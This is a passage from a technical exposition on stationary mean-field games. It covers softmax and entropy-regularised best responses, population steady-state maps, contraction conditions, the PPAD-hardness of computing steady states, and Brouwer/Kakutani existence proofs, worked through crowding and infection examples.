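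To prove the bound, let a be the best action for μ and a′ the best for μ′. The gradient for μ′ is zero at a′, so by strong concavity its size at a is at least κ‖a − a′‖. The gradient for μ is zero at a, so the size of the gradient for μ′ there is at most Gd. Hence κ‖a − a′‖ ≤ Gd. Like the paper, this proof assumes that both optima are interior, but the first-order inequalities at a boundary give the same bound.

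For example, suppose an agent in the crowding game chooses its probability p of targeting site 1 and incurs a penalty of (κ/2)(p − ½)². The best choice is p = ½ + 0.72(1 − 2m)/κ when this lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 1.44, this becomes p = 1 − m, which changes continuously with m instead of jumping.

### Entropy and the softmax policy

The last example treated the action probabilities as the continuous choice, which is possible in any game with finitely many actions. The expected value Σₐ u(a)Q(s,a) is linear in the probabilities u, so randomising alone does not make it strictly concave. We have to add a strictly concave term, or equivalently subtract a strictly convex one, called a *regulariser*.

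The usual choice is τ times the entropy H(u) = −Σₐ u(a) log u(a). Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and reaches its maximum, log|A|, when all |A| actions are equally likely. For given action values q(a), the agent maximises

Σₐ u(a)q(a) + τH(u).

At the optimum, q(a) − τ log u(a) is the same for every action. This gives the *softmax* policy

u(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ),

and the maximum is τ log Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ), a smooth substitute for the largest q.

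Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/τ, in the sense that

‖u − u′‖₁ ≤ (1/τ) maxₐ |q(a) − q′(a)|,

where u and u′ are the softmax policies for q and q′. The proof uses the strong concavity of entropy. Under the values q, choosing u′ instead of u lowers the objective by τ times the relative entropy between them, which is at least (τ/2)‖u − u′‖₁² by Pinsker's inequality. Under q′, choosing u instead of u′ costs at least the same amount. When we add the two inequalities, the entropy terms cancel and leave

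τ‖u − u′‖₁² ≤ Σₐ [q(a) − q′(a)][u(a) − u′(a)] ≤ maxₐ |q(a) − q′(a)| · ‖u − u′‖₁.

Dividing by τ‖u − u′‖₁ gives the result, which is a case of the duality between strong convexity and smoothness that Anahtarci and colleagues use in their 2020 paper. A more strongly curved regulariser makes the optimal choice less sensitive to the values. They also state that strong convexity makes the regulariser Lipschitz, which is false for entropy because its slope is infinite where a probability is zero. Their bound on the policy does not depend on this claim.

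Akbaş and colleagues reach the same constant by differentiating softmax. They sharpen it by observing that adding a constant to every q leaves the policy unchanged, so half the span of q − q′ can replace its largest absolute value. In the crowding game, the softmax probability of targeting site 1 is

p = 1/(1 + exp[−0.72(1 − 2m)/τ]).

Under the sharper bound, ‖u − u′‖₁ is at most 0.72/τ times the change in m, and this factor is exactly the slope at m = ½. With τ = 0.1, p falls only from 0.504 to 0.496 as m rises from 0.499 to 0.501.

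To bound how much the policy changes with μ, we multiply the earlier bound on the change in Q by 1/τ. The bound on Q also holds for the regularised problem, with constants that do not depend on τ, because the smooth maximum changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. A higher temperature therefore makes the policy less sensitive to the population, and a high enough temperature can help make the whole equilibrium loop a contraction.

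### Two softmax policies and their biases

There are two ways to use softmax in a dynamic problem, and Cui and Koeppl analyse both. A *Boltzmann policy* applies it to the ordinary Q. The agent evaluates each action as if it will optimise exactly from the next period on, although it will in fact keep randomising. The *entropy-regularised optimum* instead puts the smooth maximum into the Bellman equation:

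Q_τ(s,a;μ) = r(s,a,μ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a,μ) τ log Σ_b exp(Q_τ(s′,b;μ)/τ).

Applying softmax to Q_τ gives the exact optimal policy for a modified problem in which the agent also earns τ times the entropy of its action distribution in every period.

Both policies lose some ordinary reward. The smooth maximum is at least max q and equals Σu(a)q(a) + τH(u), so softmax loses at most τH(u) ≤ τ log|A| per decision. For either policy, the total discounted loss at a fixed μ is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), which is about 0.07 with two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01.

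The entropy bonus also distorts the values of states, because an agent receives more of it in states with more actions. In the infection game, only healthy agents have a choice. At x ≈ 0.171 an ordinary agent is indifferent between buying protection and not, so an agent following the Boltzmann policy buys it half the time. With τ = 0.1, the entropy-regularised agent buys it about 54% of the time, partly to stay healthy and keep collecting the bonus. Giving infected agents two identical actions would return the figure to 50%, even though the choice between them has no effect. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a uniform policy, a case of Cui and Koeppl's relative-entropy objective, also returns it to 50%.

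In either version, regularisation can also move the equilibrium. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) and *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms* (2026) both use it despite this, because it makes the response unique and well-behaved.

A low temperature reduces the bias but makes the response change sharply with the population near a tie. How close softmax is to the exact best response depends on the *action gap*, the difference in Q between the best and second-best actions. In the crowding game with τ = 0.01, agents choose the worse site less than once in a million times at m = 0.6, but 46% of the time at m = 0.501. Guo and colleagues handle this by rounding the population to a finite grid, on which the gap has a positive minimum.

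As τ goes to zero, the softmax responses approach the set-valued map. For games in which agents choose when to stop, *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves that if the populations converge as τ goes to zero, some subsequence of the regularised responses converges to an ordinary best response. The limit can be a mixture. In the crowding game, if m = ½ + 0.48τ, agents target site 1 about one third of the time however small τ is. The steep part of the softmax curve approximates the whole vertical segment, including mixtures that a tie-breaking rule would miss.

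### Average reward

Without discounting, an error in V does not shrink by a factor γ each round, so the earlier convergence argument fails. The optimality equation also changes. Akbaş and colleagues write it as

ρ + Q(s,a;μ) = r(s,a,μ) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a,μ) max_b Q(s′,b;μ),

where ρ is the highest achievable long-run average reward. Adding a constant to every Q gives another solution, so only differences in Q matter. The natural measure of error is therefore the span, which ignores constants. It is called a *seminorm* because it is zero for every constant function, not just for zero.

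The minorization condition takes the place of discounting. Let ν be the component that all the transition distributions share, and ε its total probability. When we compare two state-action pairs, the contributions of ν cancel, so only the remaining probability 1 − ε can carry an error forward. Each round therefore multiplies the span of the error by at most 1 − ε. The same bound holds when the smooth maximum replaces the ordinary one.

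*Relative value iteration* uses this fact. After each round, it subtracts the value at one reference state-action pair from all the others, which stops Q from drifting. The subtracted amount converges to ρ.

In the infection game ε = 0.3, so the constant is 0.7. If healthy agents buy protection, D = 0.8 + 0.7D, so D ≈ 2.67. Protection is now worth buying when 0.6xD exceeds 0.2, or x exceeds 0.125, compared with 0.171 under discounting. The common component also speeds up the convergence of differences between values in the discounted game. They converge at a rate of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is why D settled so much sooner than the values in the table.

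Anahtarci and colleagues (2019) instead subtract ν from the transition probabilities. With bounded rewards, this turns the average-reward problem into a discounted one with discount factor 1 − ε. The modeller must know ν to use this method, whereas relative value iteration uses only the original transition probabilities. Akbaş and colleagues prefer relative value iteration because they want to learn Q from simulated transitions.

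Their bound on the effect of the population has the same structure as the discounted one, with ε in place of 1 − γ. If L and K also limit the effects of the agent's own state and action, then

sp(Q_μ − Q_μ′) ≤ (2L/ε)(1 + K/ε)·d.

Dividing the right-hand side by 2τ bounds the change in the softmax policy in each state.

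## Computing how the population behaves under a given policy

Besides finding a best response to a fixed population, solving for an equilibrium requires computing the population distribution that results when everyone uses a given policy. This step involves no optimisation, and in the two-site game it takes one line of algebra. But when transitions depend on the population, one policy can have several steady states, and finding even one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game.

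### Three population maps

An agent who uses π while the population is at μ moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s′|s,μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a,μ).

The literature builds three maps from these probabilities, and it is easy to confuse them.

- **The one-step map** takes μ and π to next period's distribution, Γ(μ,π). Every agent moves once, with probabilities evaluated at today's μ.
- **The long-run map** takes π to every distribution ν that satisfies ν = Γ(ν,π). The transition probabilities are evaluated at ν itself.
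- **The frozen-kernel map** takes μ and π to every invariant distribution of the ordinary Markov chain with probabilities P_π(s′|s,μ). Here μ stays fixed inside P even if the answer ν is different. The result is where a small group of agents would settle if the rest of the population stayed at μ forever.

In the infection game with nobody protected and 20% of agents infected, the one-step map gives 23.6%, as before. The frozen-kernel map holds the infection risk at 0.12 and the recovery probability at 0.3, so the infected share settles at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.3), or about 28.6%. The long-run map does not depend on the 20%, and we will see that it has two values, 0 and 50%.

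All three give the same steady states. If μ = Γ(μ,π), then μ is a value of the long-run map at π and is invariant for the chain frozen at μ. The converses also hold, because each condition means that the probabilities P_π(s′|s,μ) map μ to itself. *Wright–Fisher kernels* (2024) adds that a population-dependent chain started at such a distribution has the same law as the ordinary chain frozen at that distribution. This justifies the Bellman equations of the previous section.

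### When transitions ignore the population

If P does not depend on μ, freezing it changes nothing, so the long-run and frozen-kernel maps coincide. The steady state solves ν(s′) = Σₛ ν(s)P_π(s′|s) together with Σₛ ν(s) = 1. These equations are linear, and a computer solves them easily even for thousands of states. In the two-site game they give

m = (0.1 + 0.8q) / (1 − 0.8(p − q)),

where p and q are again the probabilities of targeting site 1 from site 1 and from site 2. If everyone always targets site 1, its share is 0.9. If everyone always stays, it is 0.5.

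A finite chain has a unique invariant distribution if it has only one *recurrent class*, a set of states that agents cannot leave and within which they can get from any state to any other. If there are several recurrent classes, each has its own invariant distribution, and every weighted average of these distributions is also invariant. *Nonlinear Markov Chains with Finite State Space* (2020) uses this fact in its continuous-time setting.

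If agents in the two-site game always landed where they aimed, each site would be a recurrent class under "always stay", and any split of the population would persist. Policies close to "always stay" would have a unique steady state, but small changes in the policy could shift it greatly. If agents left site 1 with probability 0.001 and site 2 with probability 0.003, site 1 would end up with 75% of the population, and swapping the two probabilities would leave it with 25%. The 0.1 chance of missing the target avoids these problems.

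A chain can have a unique invariant distribution without converging to it. Under "always switch" with perfect aim, the even split is the only invariant distribution, but any other population swaps sides forever. Light and Weintraub therefore require what they call *X-ergodicity*, meaning that for every frozen population, the chain has exactly one invariant distribution and converges to it from every starting point.

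### Several steady states under one policy

In the infection game with nobody protected, next period's infected share is

x′ = 0.7x + 0.6x(1 − x).

Setting x′ = x gives x = 0 or 0.3 = 0.6(1 − x), so x = 0.5. At x = 0.5, each infected agent causes 0.3 new infections per period on average and recovers with probability 0.3, so the number of infected agents stays constant.

X-ergodicity does not rule out multiple steady states. For any fixed x, the ordinary chain has one recurrent class, and its infected share converges to x/(x + 0.5). There are two steady states because both x = 0 and x = 0.5 satisfy x = x/(x + 0.5).

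The two steady states differ in stability. Near x = 0, the infected share grows by a factor of about 1.3 per period. Near x = 0.5, the distance to the steady state shrinks by a factor of about 0.7 per period. Any population with some infection therefore ends up at 50% infected, and only a population with none stays at 0. The long-run map includes both values because consistency does not depend on whether a population would reach them.

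In a stationary game, a strategy may have more than one steady-state distribution, so Neumann defines an equilibrium as a pair of a distribution and a strategy. In a time-varying game, by contrast, the starting distribution and the strategy determine the population's whole path.

Now add a 0.01 chance per period that a healthy agent catches the infection from outside the population:

x′ = 0.7x + (0.01 + 0.6x)(1 − x).

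A steady state solves 0.6x² − 0.29x − 0.01 = 0, whose roots are about 0.516 and −0.032. The upper steady state has barely changed, but the lower root is now negative and no longer describes a population. Starting from no infections, the infected share now passes 25% in the tenth period and converges to 51.6%.

The outside infection matters because it lets agents get from either state to the other whatever the population is. *Nonlinear Markov Chains with Finite State Space* uses the fact that every steady state then has agents in all states, so x = 0 is impossible. There can still be several steady states with both healthy and infected agents. If catching the infection takes two exposures, so that a healthy agent's risk is 0.9x², and recovery has probability 0.2, the steady states without outside infection are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With an added outside risk of 0.01 there are still three, at about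 6%, 25% and 68%. The middle one is unstable and separates the populations that end up at 6% from those that end up at 68%.

Linear algebra cannot solve for ν here, because the transition probabilities depend on ν. *Invariant Distributions in Nonlinear Markov Chains with Aggregators* (2023) notes that the one-step map of such a chain is generally not a contraction, and instead uses monotonicity conditions to prove that the invariant distribution is unique.

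### Joining the maps to a best response

To close the equilibrium loop, we start from μ, find all the best responses to it, and apply one of the three maps to each. Because the maps agree on steady states, the three loops have the same fixed points, the equilibrium distributions. They differ in almost everything else:

| | One-step | Frozen-kernel | Long-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for one policy | One multiplication | Linear equations | Nonlinear equations if P depends on μ |
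| Several values for one policy | Never | Only with several recurrent classes | Possible even when every frozen chain has one class |
| Continuity, if P is continuous | Always | With one recurrent class throughout | Can jump |
| Set of values over all best responses | Convex | Convex | Not always convex |

The two-exposure infection shows how the long-run map can jump. If a share c of healthy agents is protected, the average risk falls to 0.9(1 − c)x². As c rises from zero, the steady states at 1/3 and 2/3 approach each other, meet at 1/2 when c = 1/9, and then vanish. With slightly more protection, a population that had settled near 50% infected loses its infection entirely. For any frozen x, by contrast, the frozen-kernel and one-step maps both change smoothly with c.

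Convexity matters because Kakutani's theorem requires it. The set of best responses to μ is convex, and for fixed μ the one-step map is linear in the policy, so its values form a convex set. The frozen-kernel map is not linear in the policy, but Neumann gets around this with a change of variables. Let z(s,a) = ν(s)π(a|s) be the share of agents who are in state s and take action a. Then ν is invariant under some best response exactly when z is a probability distribution that satisfies

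Σₐ z(s′,a) = Σₛ Σₐ z(s,a) P(s′|s,a,μ) for every s′,

and z(s,a) = 0 whenever a is not optimal in s. With μ frozen, all of these conditions are linear in z, so the average of two solutions is another solution. (Neumann's formal definition also chooses ν to maximise the stationary reward, which amounts to optimising the long-run average. In the infection game this would put the threshold for protection at 0.125 instead of 0.171. The proof of convexity works for the map that Neumann describes in words, which takes the discounted best responses as given.)

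Neumann shows that if agents can always get from every state to every other, this set is the smallest convex set containing the frozen distributions of the deterministic optimal policies. In the crowding game at m = ½, where every policy is optimal, the four deterministic policies give shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 at site 1. The set is therefore the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which includes ½.

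The change of variables fails for the long-run map, where P depends on ν and therefore on z. The infection game's long-run values are 0 and 0.5, with none in between, when nobody is protected.

The maps also behave differently under iteration. From x = 0.2 with nobody protected, the one-step map gives 23.6%, 27.3% and 31.1%, while the frozen-kernel map gives 28.6%, 36.4% and 42.1%. In a two-state game, the one-step map moves the population part of the way towards the frozen-kernel value, or past it if agents switch states often enough. Here it covers a fraction 0.3 + 0.6x of the distance.

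Smaller steps can change the outcome when agents re-optimise after each one. In the machine-repair example, the long-run loop alternated between 80% and 90% of machines working. The one-step loop goes from 80% to 90% and then to 85%, because one period of ordinary repair closes only half the gap between 90% and 80%. The equilibrium distribution has 85% of machines working, but the loop does not stay there. Owners are indifferent between rushed and ordinary repair at 85%, and the share returns to 90% if the analyst breaks the tie in favour of rushing, or cycles through 82.5%, 90% and 85% if the analyst picks ordinary repair.

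### A sufficient condition for a unique steady state

One way to rule out multiple steady states is to make the one-step map a contraction for every policy. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, use three constants, all measured with ‖·‖₁:

- K_μ is the constant K from the bound on Q: if μ changes by d, an agent's next-state distribution changes by at most K_μ·d.
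- K_s is the largest difference between the next-state distributions of two agents in different states who take the same action and face the same population.
- K_a is the largest difference between the next-state distributions of two agents in the same state who take different actions.

K_s and K_a are at most 2, because no two probability distributions are further apart than that. For every policy π,

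‖Γ(μ,π) − Γ(μ′,π)‖₁ ≤ L‖μ − μ′‖₁, where L = K_μ + K_s/2 + K_a/2.

To prove this, we change the population from μ′ to μ in two stages. First we change it only inside P, which alters next period's distribution by at most K_μ‖μ − μ′‖₁. Then we move the agents themselves. Since the shares sum to 1, only ½‖μ − μ′‖₁ of the population has to change state. Each agent who moves may face different transitions, with a contribution of at most K_s from the change of state and at most K_a from the different action the policy may prescribe there. Adding the two stages gives the bound.

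If L < 1, each policy has exactly one steady state, and the population converges to it from any starting distribution. In the two-site game, transitions do not depend on the population or the current site, so K_μ = K_s = 0. The two targets give the next-state distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which differ by 1.6, so L = 0.8. The policy "always stay" attains this value because its update, m′ = 0.1 + 0.8m, multiplies distances by exactly 0.8. Under a coin flip, the population reaches the even split in one period.

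The condition also bounds how much the steady state changes with the policy. Let ν and ν′ be the steady states of π and π′, and let ‖π − π′‖₁ be the largest difference between the two policies in any state. Then

‖ν − ν′‖₁ ≤ L‖ν − ν′‖₁ + (K_a/2)‖π − π′‖₁,

so the long-run map has Lipschitz constant K_a/(2(1 − L)). In the two-site game this is 4. The bound is nearly tight when agents rarely move. Suppose they stay put 99% of the time, so that p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, and then lower both probabilities by one point. Site 1's share falls from 50% to 46.3%, because the small bias accumulates over many periods.

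The infection game fails the condition, since K_μ = 0.6, K_s = 1.4 and K_a = 1.2 give L = 1.9. For the policy in which nobody is protected, we can drop the action term, which leaves 1.3, exactly the growth factor near x = 0. With the outside infection, the steady state is unique even though the growth factor near x = 0 is still 1.29, so L < 1 is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

The condition L < 1 can be far from necessary. If the infection risk were βx instead of 0.6x, L would be 0.7 + 2β, which is below 1 only for β < 0.15, but the infection dies out under every policy when β is at most 0.3. The condition always fails in models where agents climb a long ladder of states one rung at a time. For example, two firms at opposite ends of a quality ladder cannot reach the same state next period, so K_s = 2 and L is at least 1 even if the firms have no effect on one another. Looking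 several periods ahead can sometimes still establish uniqueness, because the steady state is unique if applying the one-step map some fixed number of times gives a contraction.

### How hard the general problem is

Without such a condition, a steady state still exists whenever P is continuous, but there may be no efficient way to find one. In their 2024 paper, Yardim and colleagues study the following problem. The input is a finite game and a policy π, with transition probabilities built from the population shares by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maxima and minima. The task is to find a distribution μ such that

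|Γ(μ,π)(s) − μ(s)| ≤ ε/|S| for every state s,

where |S| is the number of states. They prove that for some constant ε > 0 this problem is *PPAD-complete*.

PPAD (Polynomial Parity Arguments on Directed graphs) is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem is End-of-the-Line, which uses a directed graph whose nodes are all the strings of n bits, with at most one arrow into each node and at most one out of it. The graph is specified by two short programs that compute the next and previous nodes for any given node. We know one node where a path starts, and the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the graph is finite and the path from the known node can never revisit a node. Following the path can take a very long time because the graph has 2ⁿ nodes, or about 10³⁰ when n = 100.

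A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into End-of-the-Line, PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be translated efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if both hold. PPAD-complete problems include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game and finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the usual belief that none exists.

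Finding a steady state is in PPAD because steady states are fixed points of a continuous map. To prove that the problem is also PPAD-hard, Yardim and colleagues show that a population can encode a *generalized circuit*, which is a set of nodes with values between 0 and 1, each determined by a gate. A gate can set its node to 0 or 1, set it to a weighted sum of two other nodes (cut off at 0 and 1), or compare two nodes and output roughly 1 or 0. A generalized circuit may contain loops, so we cannot compute the values in order as we would in an ordinary circuit. Finding values that satisfy all the gates at once, up to a small error, is a standard PPAD-complete problem.

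The translation works as follows for a circuit with V nodes:

1. Create one base state, plus one state for each node of the circuit. Let θ = 1/(8V).
2. Read the value of a node as its state's population share divided by θ, cut off at 1.
3. Send every agent in a node's state back to the base state next period.
4. Let g be the output that the node's gate should have, given the current values of its inputs. Send agents from the base state to the node's state with probability θg/max{¼, μ(base)}, and leave the rest in the base state.

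In a steady state, the node states together never hold more than 1/8 of the population, so μ(base) is well above ¼. The inflow into a node's state is then μ(base) × θg/μ(base) = θg. Everyone who was there before has left, so the state's share is θg and the node's value is g, as the gate requires. So every steady state solves the circuit. The ¼ in the formula only keeps the probabilities continuous and valid for populations far from a steady state.

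In a small example with two nodes, w is fixed at 1 and v is set to w − v, so the only solution is v = ½. Here θ = 1/16, so the steady state has 1/16 of the agents in w's state, 1/32 in v's state and 29/32 in the base state. Simulation would not find this steady state, because if w's state has its steady share and v's state starts empty, v alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

An approximate steady state also gives approximate node values. An error of ε/|S| in a population share becomes an error of at most 8ε in a node's value, since dividing by θ multiplies the error by 8V and |S| = V + 1. A comparison gate would make the probabilities discontinuous, so the construction replaces the gate's jump with a ramp of slope 1/(8ε).

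These populations have only one action, so every policy is optimal and every steady state is an equilibrium. The difficulty comes entirely from the population's dynamics, and finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a steady state. Because of their steep ramps, these games don't satisfy L < 1, the condition under which repeatedly applying the one-step map reaches the required accuracy in about log(2|S|/ε)/log(1/L) steps. The theorem also concerns the worst case as the number of states grows. A two-state game has only one unknown share, so bisection finds a steady state quickly.

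The result affects algorithms that assume a routine for computing steady states. Yardim and colleagues point out that Cui and Koeppl's method relies on such a routine, and that one may not exist in general.

### Recent results on PPAD

The 2024 theorem establishes hardness only for some unspecified constant ε, but a newer result on circuits gives an explicit range. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) proves that solving a generalized circuit to within ε is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. The previous hardness bound was 1/10. The hard circuits also use OR gates, which a population can represent with a similar ramp. Since the translation multiplies errors by at most 8, finding a steady state to within ε is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/48. This bound depends on the choice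 of θ and is not a sharp threshold. The polynomial-time result does not carry over, because the translation turns circuits into populations and not the reverse.

An analyst might ask only that the total imbalance, summed over all states, be below some constant. This weaker problem would also be hard if the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture* is true. The conjecture says that for some constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even a fraction 1 − δ of a circuit's gates to within ε. It applies here because, in the populations above, a small total imbalance means that only a small fraction of the states can be badly out of balance. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that the circuit problem can be solved in polynomial time when δ is above 1/5.

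*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) gives new evidence that PPAD itself is hard. It constructs a PPAD problem that is hard on average for algorithms with access to a random string. Average-case hardness is stronger than worst-case hardness, but the result holds in an idealised model and does not prove that PPAD problems lack polynomial-time algorithms.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 does not settle whether PPAD is in P. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a logical formula, takes exponential time. A computer can check a proposed steady state quickly, so the search for one can be written as a 3-SAT problem. But the new algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, still needs more than polynomial time. Proving that PPAD is outside P would also prove that P ≠ NP. OpenAI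 released solutions to 372 open problems that same month, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of them brings P versus NP closer to an answer.

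## Proving that an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium distribution is a fixed point of the loop from a population to its best responses and back to a population. Two classical theorems prove that such points exist without computing them. Both use a nonempty, compact and convex subset K of a finite-dimensional space.

- **Brouwer's theorem:** every continuous map from K to itself has a fixed point.
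- **Kakutani's theorem:** if a set-valued map F assigns to each x in K a nonempty, convex subset F(x) of K, and F has a closed graph, then some x belongs to its own F(x).

In a game with finitely many states, K is the set of all population distributions. With two states it is the interval from 0 to 1, and Brouwer's theorem reduces to the intermediate value theorem. A continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1 must meet the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem also allows the curve to contain vertical segments, as long as they have no gaps.

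Brouwer's theorem is enough when each population has a single best response that changes continuously with the population. Kakutani's theorem also covers the case where agents can be indifferent between actions, which is almost unavoidable when there are finitely many actions. Both theorems apply even if the loop is not a contraction, but they don't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or give a way to compute it.

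### A single, continuous best response

If each population μ has only one best response π_μ, and both π_μ and the transition probabilities change continuously with μ, then so does next period's population Γ(μ,π_μ). Brouwer's theorem then gives a μ with μ = Γ(μ,π_μ). In the crowding game with a quadratic penalty (κ = 1.44), every agent targets site 1 with probability 1 − m. Next period's share is 0.1 + 0.8(1 − m) = 0.9 − 0.8m, which equals m when m = ½. Softmax policies are also continuous in μ, so every finite game with continuous rewards and transitions has an equilibrium in softmax policies at each positive temperature.

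Light and Weintraub prove a version for any compact state space, which can be finite, countable or a continuum such as an interval of capacities. They assume that rewards are bounded and continuous, that next period's state depends continuously on the current state, the action and the population, and that the set of feasible actions is compact and varies continuously with the state. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists if there is only one optimal action in each state for each population.

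The hard part is continuity. Let populations μₙ converge weakly to μ, which means that the average of every continuous function converges. Take such a function f, and let Fₙ(x) be its expected value next period for an agent now in state x when the population is μₙ. Let F(x) be the same quantity for μ. The average of f in next period's population is ∫Fₙ dμₙ, in which both the integrand and the distribution change with n. The ordinary bounded convergence theorem covers a changing integrand, and weak convergence covers a changing distribution, but neither covers both at once. Light and Weintraub use a generalised convergence theorem here. On a compact state space, a more elementary argument also works. The optimal action is jointly continuous in the state and the population, so Fₙ converges to F uniformly, and both terms on the right of

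|∫Fₙ dμₙ − ∫F dμ| ≤ max|Fₙ − F| + |∫F dμₙ − ∫F dμ|

go to zero. The map advances the population by only one period, so the proof does not require each policy to have a unique steady state.

As a corollary, Light and Weintraub prove existence under concavity conditions that make the best response unique. Their capacity model does not quite satisfy these conditions because its investment cost is linear, so the reward is not strictly concave in the action. The theorem itself still applies when extra capacity is always valuable and investment has an upper limit, since the best response is then unique and capacity stays bounded. The industry therefore has a steady state in which every firm uses the same non-random investment rule.

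### Finite games with ties

The game has a stationary equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in μ, and γ is below 1. The equilibrium policy may be randomised.

The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the frozen-kernel map, using the state-action frequencies z(s,a) from the previous section. Let Z(μ) be the set of frequencies that are positive only for optimal actions and satisfy the balance equations with P frozen at μ. Let F(μ) be the set of state distributions ν(s) = Σₐ z(s,a) for z in Z(μ).

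1. **F(μ) is nonempty.** Pick one optimal action in each state. With μ frozen, an agent who follows this policy moves according to an ordinary Markov chain with finitely many states, which has an invariant distribution ν. Assign all of ν(s) to the chosen action.
2. **F(μ) is convex.** As before, both conditions are linear in z when μ is fixed.
3. **F has a closed graph.** Let μₙ → μ and νₙ → ν, with νₙ in F(μₙ), and choose a zₙ in Z(μₙ) that has state shares νₙ. By compactness, a subsequence of the zₙ converges to some z, whose state shares are ν. The balance equations hold in the limit because P is continuous in μ. The optimality condition holds too, by the argument that gave the best-response map a closed graph. Hence z is in Z(μ) and ν is in F(μ).
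4. **A fixed point gives a policy.** By Kakutani's theorem, some μ belongs to F(μ). Take the corresponding z, and set π(a|s) = z(s,a)/μ(s) in every occupied state. In empty states, choose any optimal action. This policy uses only optimal actions, so it is a best response from every state. Substituting z(s,a) = μ(s)π(a|s) into the balance equations gives μ = Γ(μ,π).

In the crowding game, the fixed point is m = ½, and several frequencies z support it. If all four state-action pairs have frequency ¼, step 4 gives a coin flip at each site. If half the agents are at site 1 and target it, and the other half are at site 2 and target it, step 4 gives "always stay".

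The one-step map also has convex values and gives an even shorter proof. The frozen-kernel version is more useful when the state space is unbounded, because it lets one bound the size of the invariant distributions.

Step 2 would fail for the long-run map, because its balance equations are not linear in z. Kakutani's theorem therefore does not apply directly to the long-run loop, but the loop still has a fixed point because it has the same fixed points as the frozen-kernel loop.

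Existence can also be proved without set-valued maps. For each temperature τ > 0, Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium (μ_τ, π_τ) in entropy-regularised softmax policies. Along some sequence of temperatures falling to zero, these pairs converge to a pair (μ, π). The softmax probability of any action that is strictly suboptimal at μ goes to zero, so π uses only optimal actions, and continuity gives μ = Γ(μ, π). The limit is therefore an equilibrium of the original, unregularised game, possibly with a randomised policy.

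### The equilibria of the infection game

Neumann suggests finding every equilibrium of a finite game by dividing the population distributions into regions according to which actions are optimal, then looking in each region for steady states of the policies that are optimal there. In the infection game, protection is worth buying when the infected share x exceeds 0.074/0.432 ≈ 0.171, so the three cases are x below, at and above this threshold.

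| Infected share | Best response when healthy | Steady states under it | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.171 | Unprotected | 0 and 0.5 | x = 0 |
| 0.171 | Any mixture | 0, and up to 0.5 depending on the mixture | x ≈ 0.171 |
| Above 0.171 | Protected | 0 | None |

In the equilibrium at x = 0, nobody is infected and nobody buys protection. For the other one, suppose that a share c of healthy agents is protected. New infections match recoveries when

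0.6x(1 − x)(1 − c) = 0.3x.

At x ≈ 0.171 this gives 1 − c ≈ 0.603, so about 60% of healthy agents go unprotected and the rest protect themselves. Each period, 5.1% of the population catches the infection and the same share recovers.

Healthy agents are worse off in the equilibrium with infection. Their value is 0 when there is no infection and −2 at x ≈ 0.171. The −2 is the cost of buying protection forever, and agents who go unprotected get the same value because healthy agents are indifferent between the two choices at this infected share. If all healthy agents kept buying protection, the infected share would fall by 30% per period and the infection would die out, but an individual agent has no reason to pay once x drops below about 0.171.

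Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in this game, but the infection-free population is already one, so the theorem does not show that an equilibrium with infection exists. Work on epidemics without immunity, known as SIS models (susceptible, infected, susceptible again), often excludes the infection-free case by definition. *Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* (2024) defines a stationary Nash equilibrium at the unique nonzero infection level. *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (2025), which models two strains of a virus, instead requires the infection levels to be a stable equilibrium of the epidemic given how many agents protect themselves. That requirement would also exclude x = 0 here, because x = 0 is unstable when nobody is protected.

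The equilibrium with infection has a more elementary existence proof. In the infection game, as in the bi-virus model, infection levels fall as more agents protect themselves. When nobody is protected, the nonzero steady-state infection level is 50%, and the benefit of protection is well above its cost. As c rises to one half, this level falls continuously to zero, where protection has no benefit. The benefit must therefore equal the cost at some c in between.

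A small change to the model also ensures that the equilibrium guaranteed by Kakutani's theorem has infection. Suppose again that an unprotected agent has an extra 0.01 chance per period of catching the infection from outside the population, and that protection blocks this too. Then x = 0 is a steady state only if every healthy agent is protected, but no agent wants protection at x = 0, so x = 0 is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has about 15.5% of agents infected and 53% of healthy agents unprotected.

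### A continuous-time proof and a static game

Neumann uses the same change of variables to prove existence for finite games in continuous time. Under action a, agents jump from state i to state j at rate Q_ija(μ), and the balance condition is Σᵢ Σₐ z(i,a) Q_ija(μ) = 0 for every j. The theorem requires no more assumptions than the corresponding theorem for time-varying equilibria, whereas an earlier treatment by Gomes and colleagues required additional ones in the stationary case.

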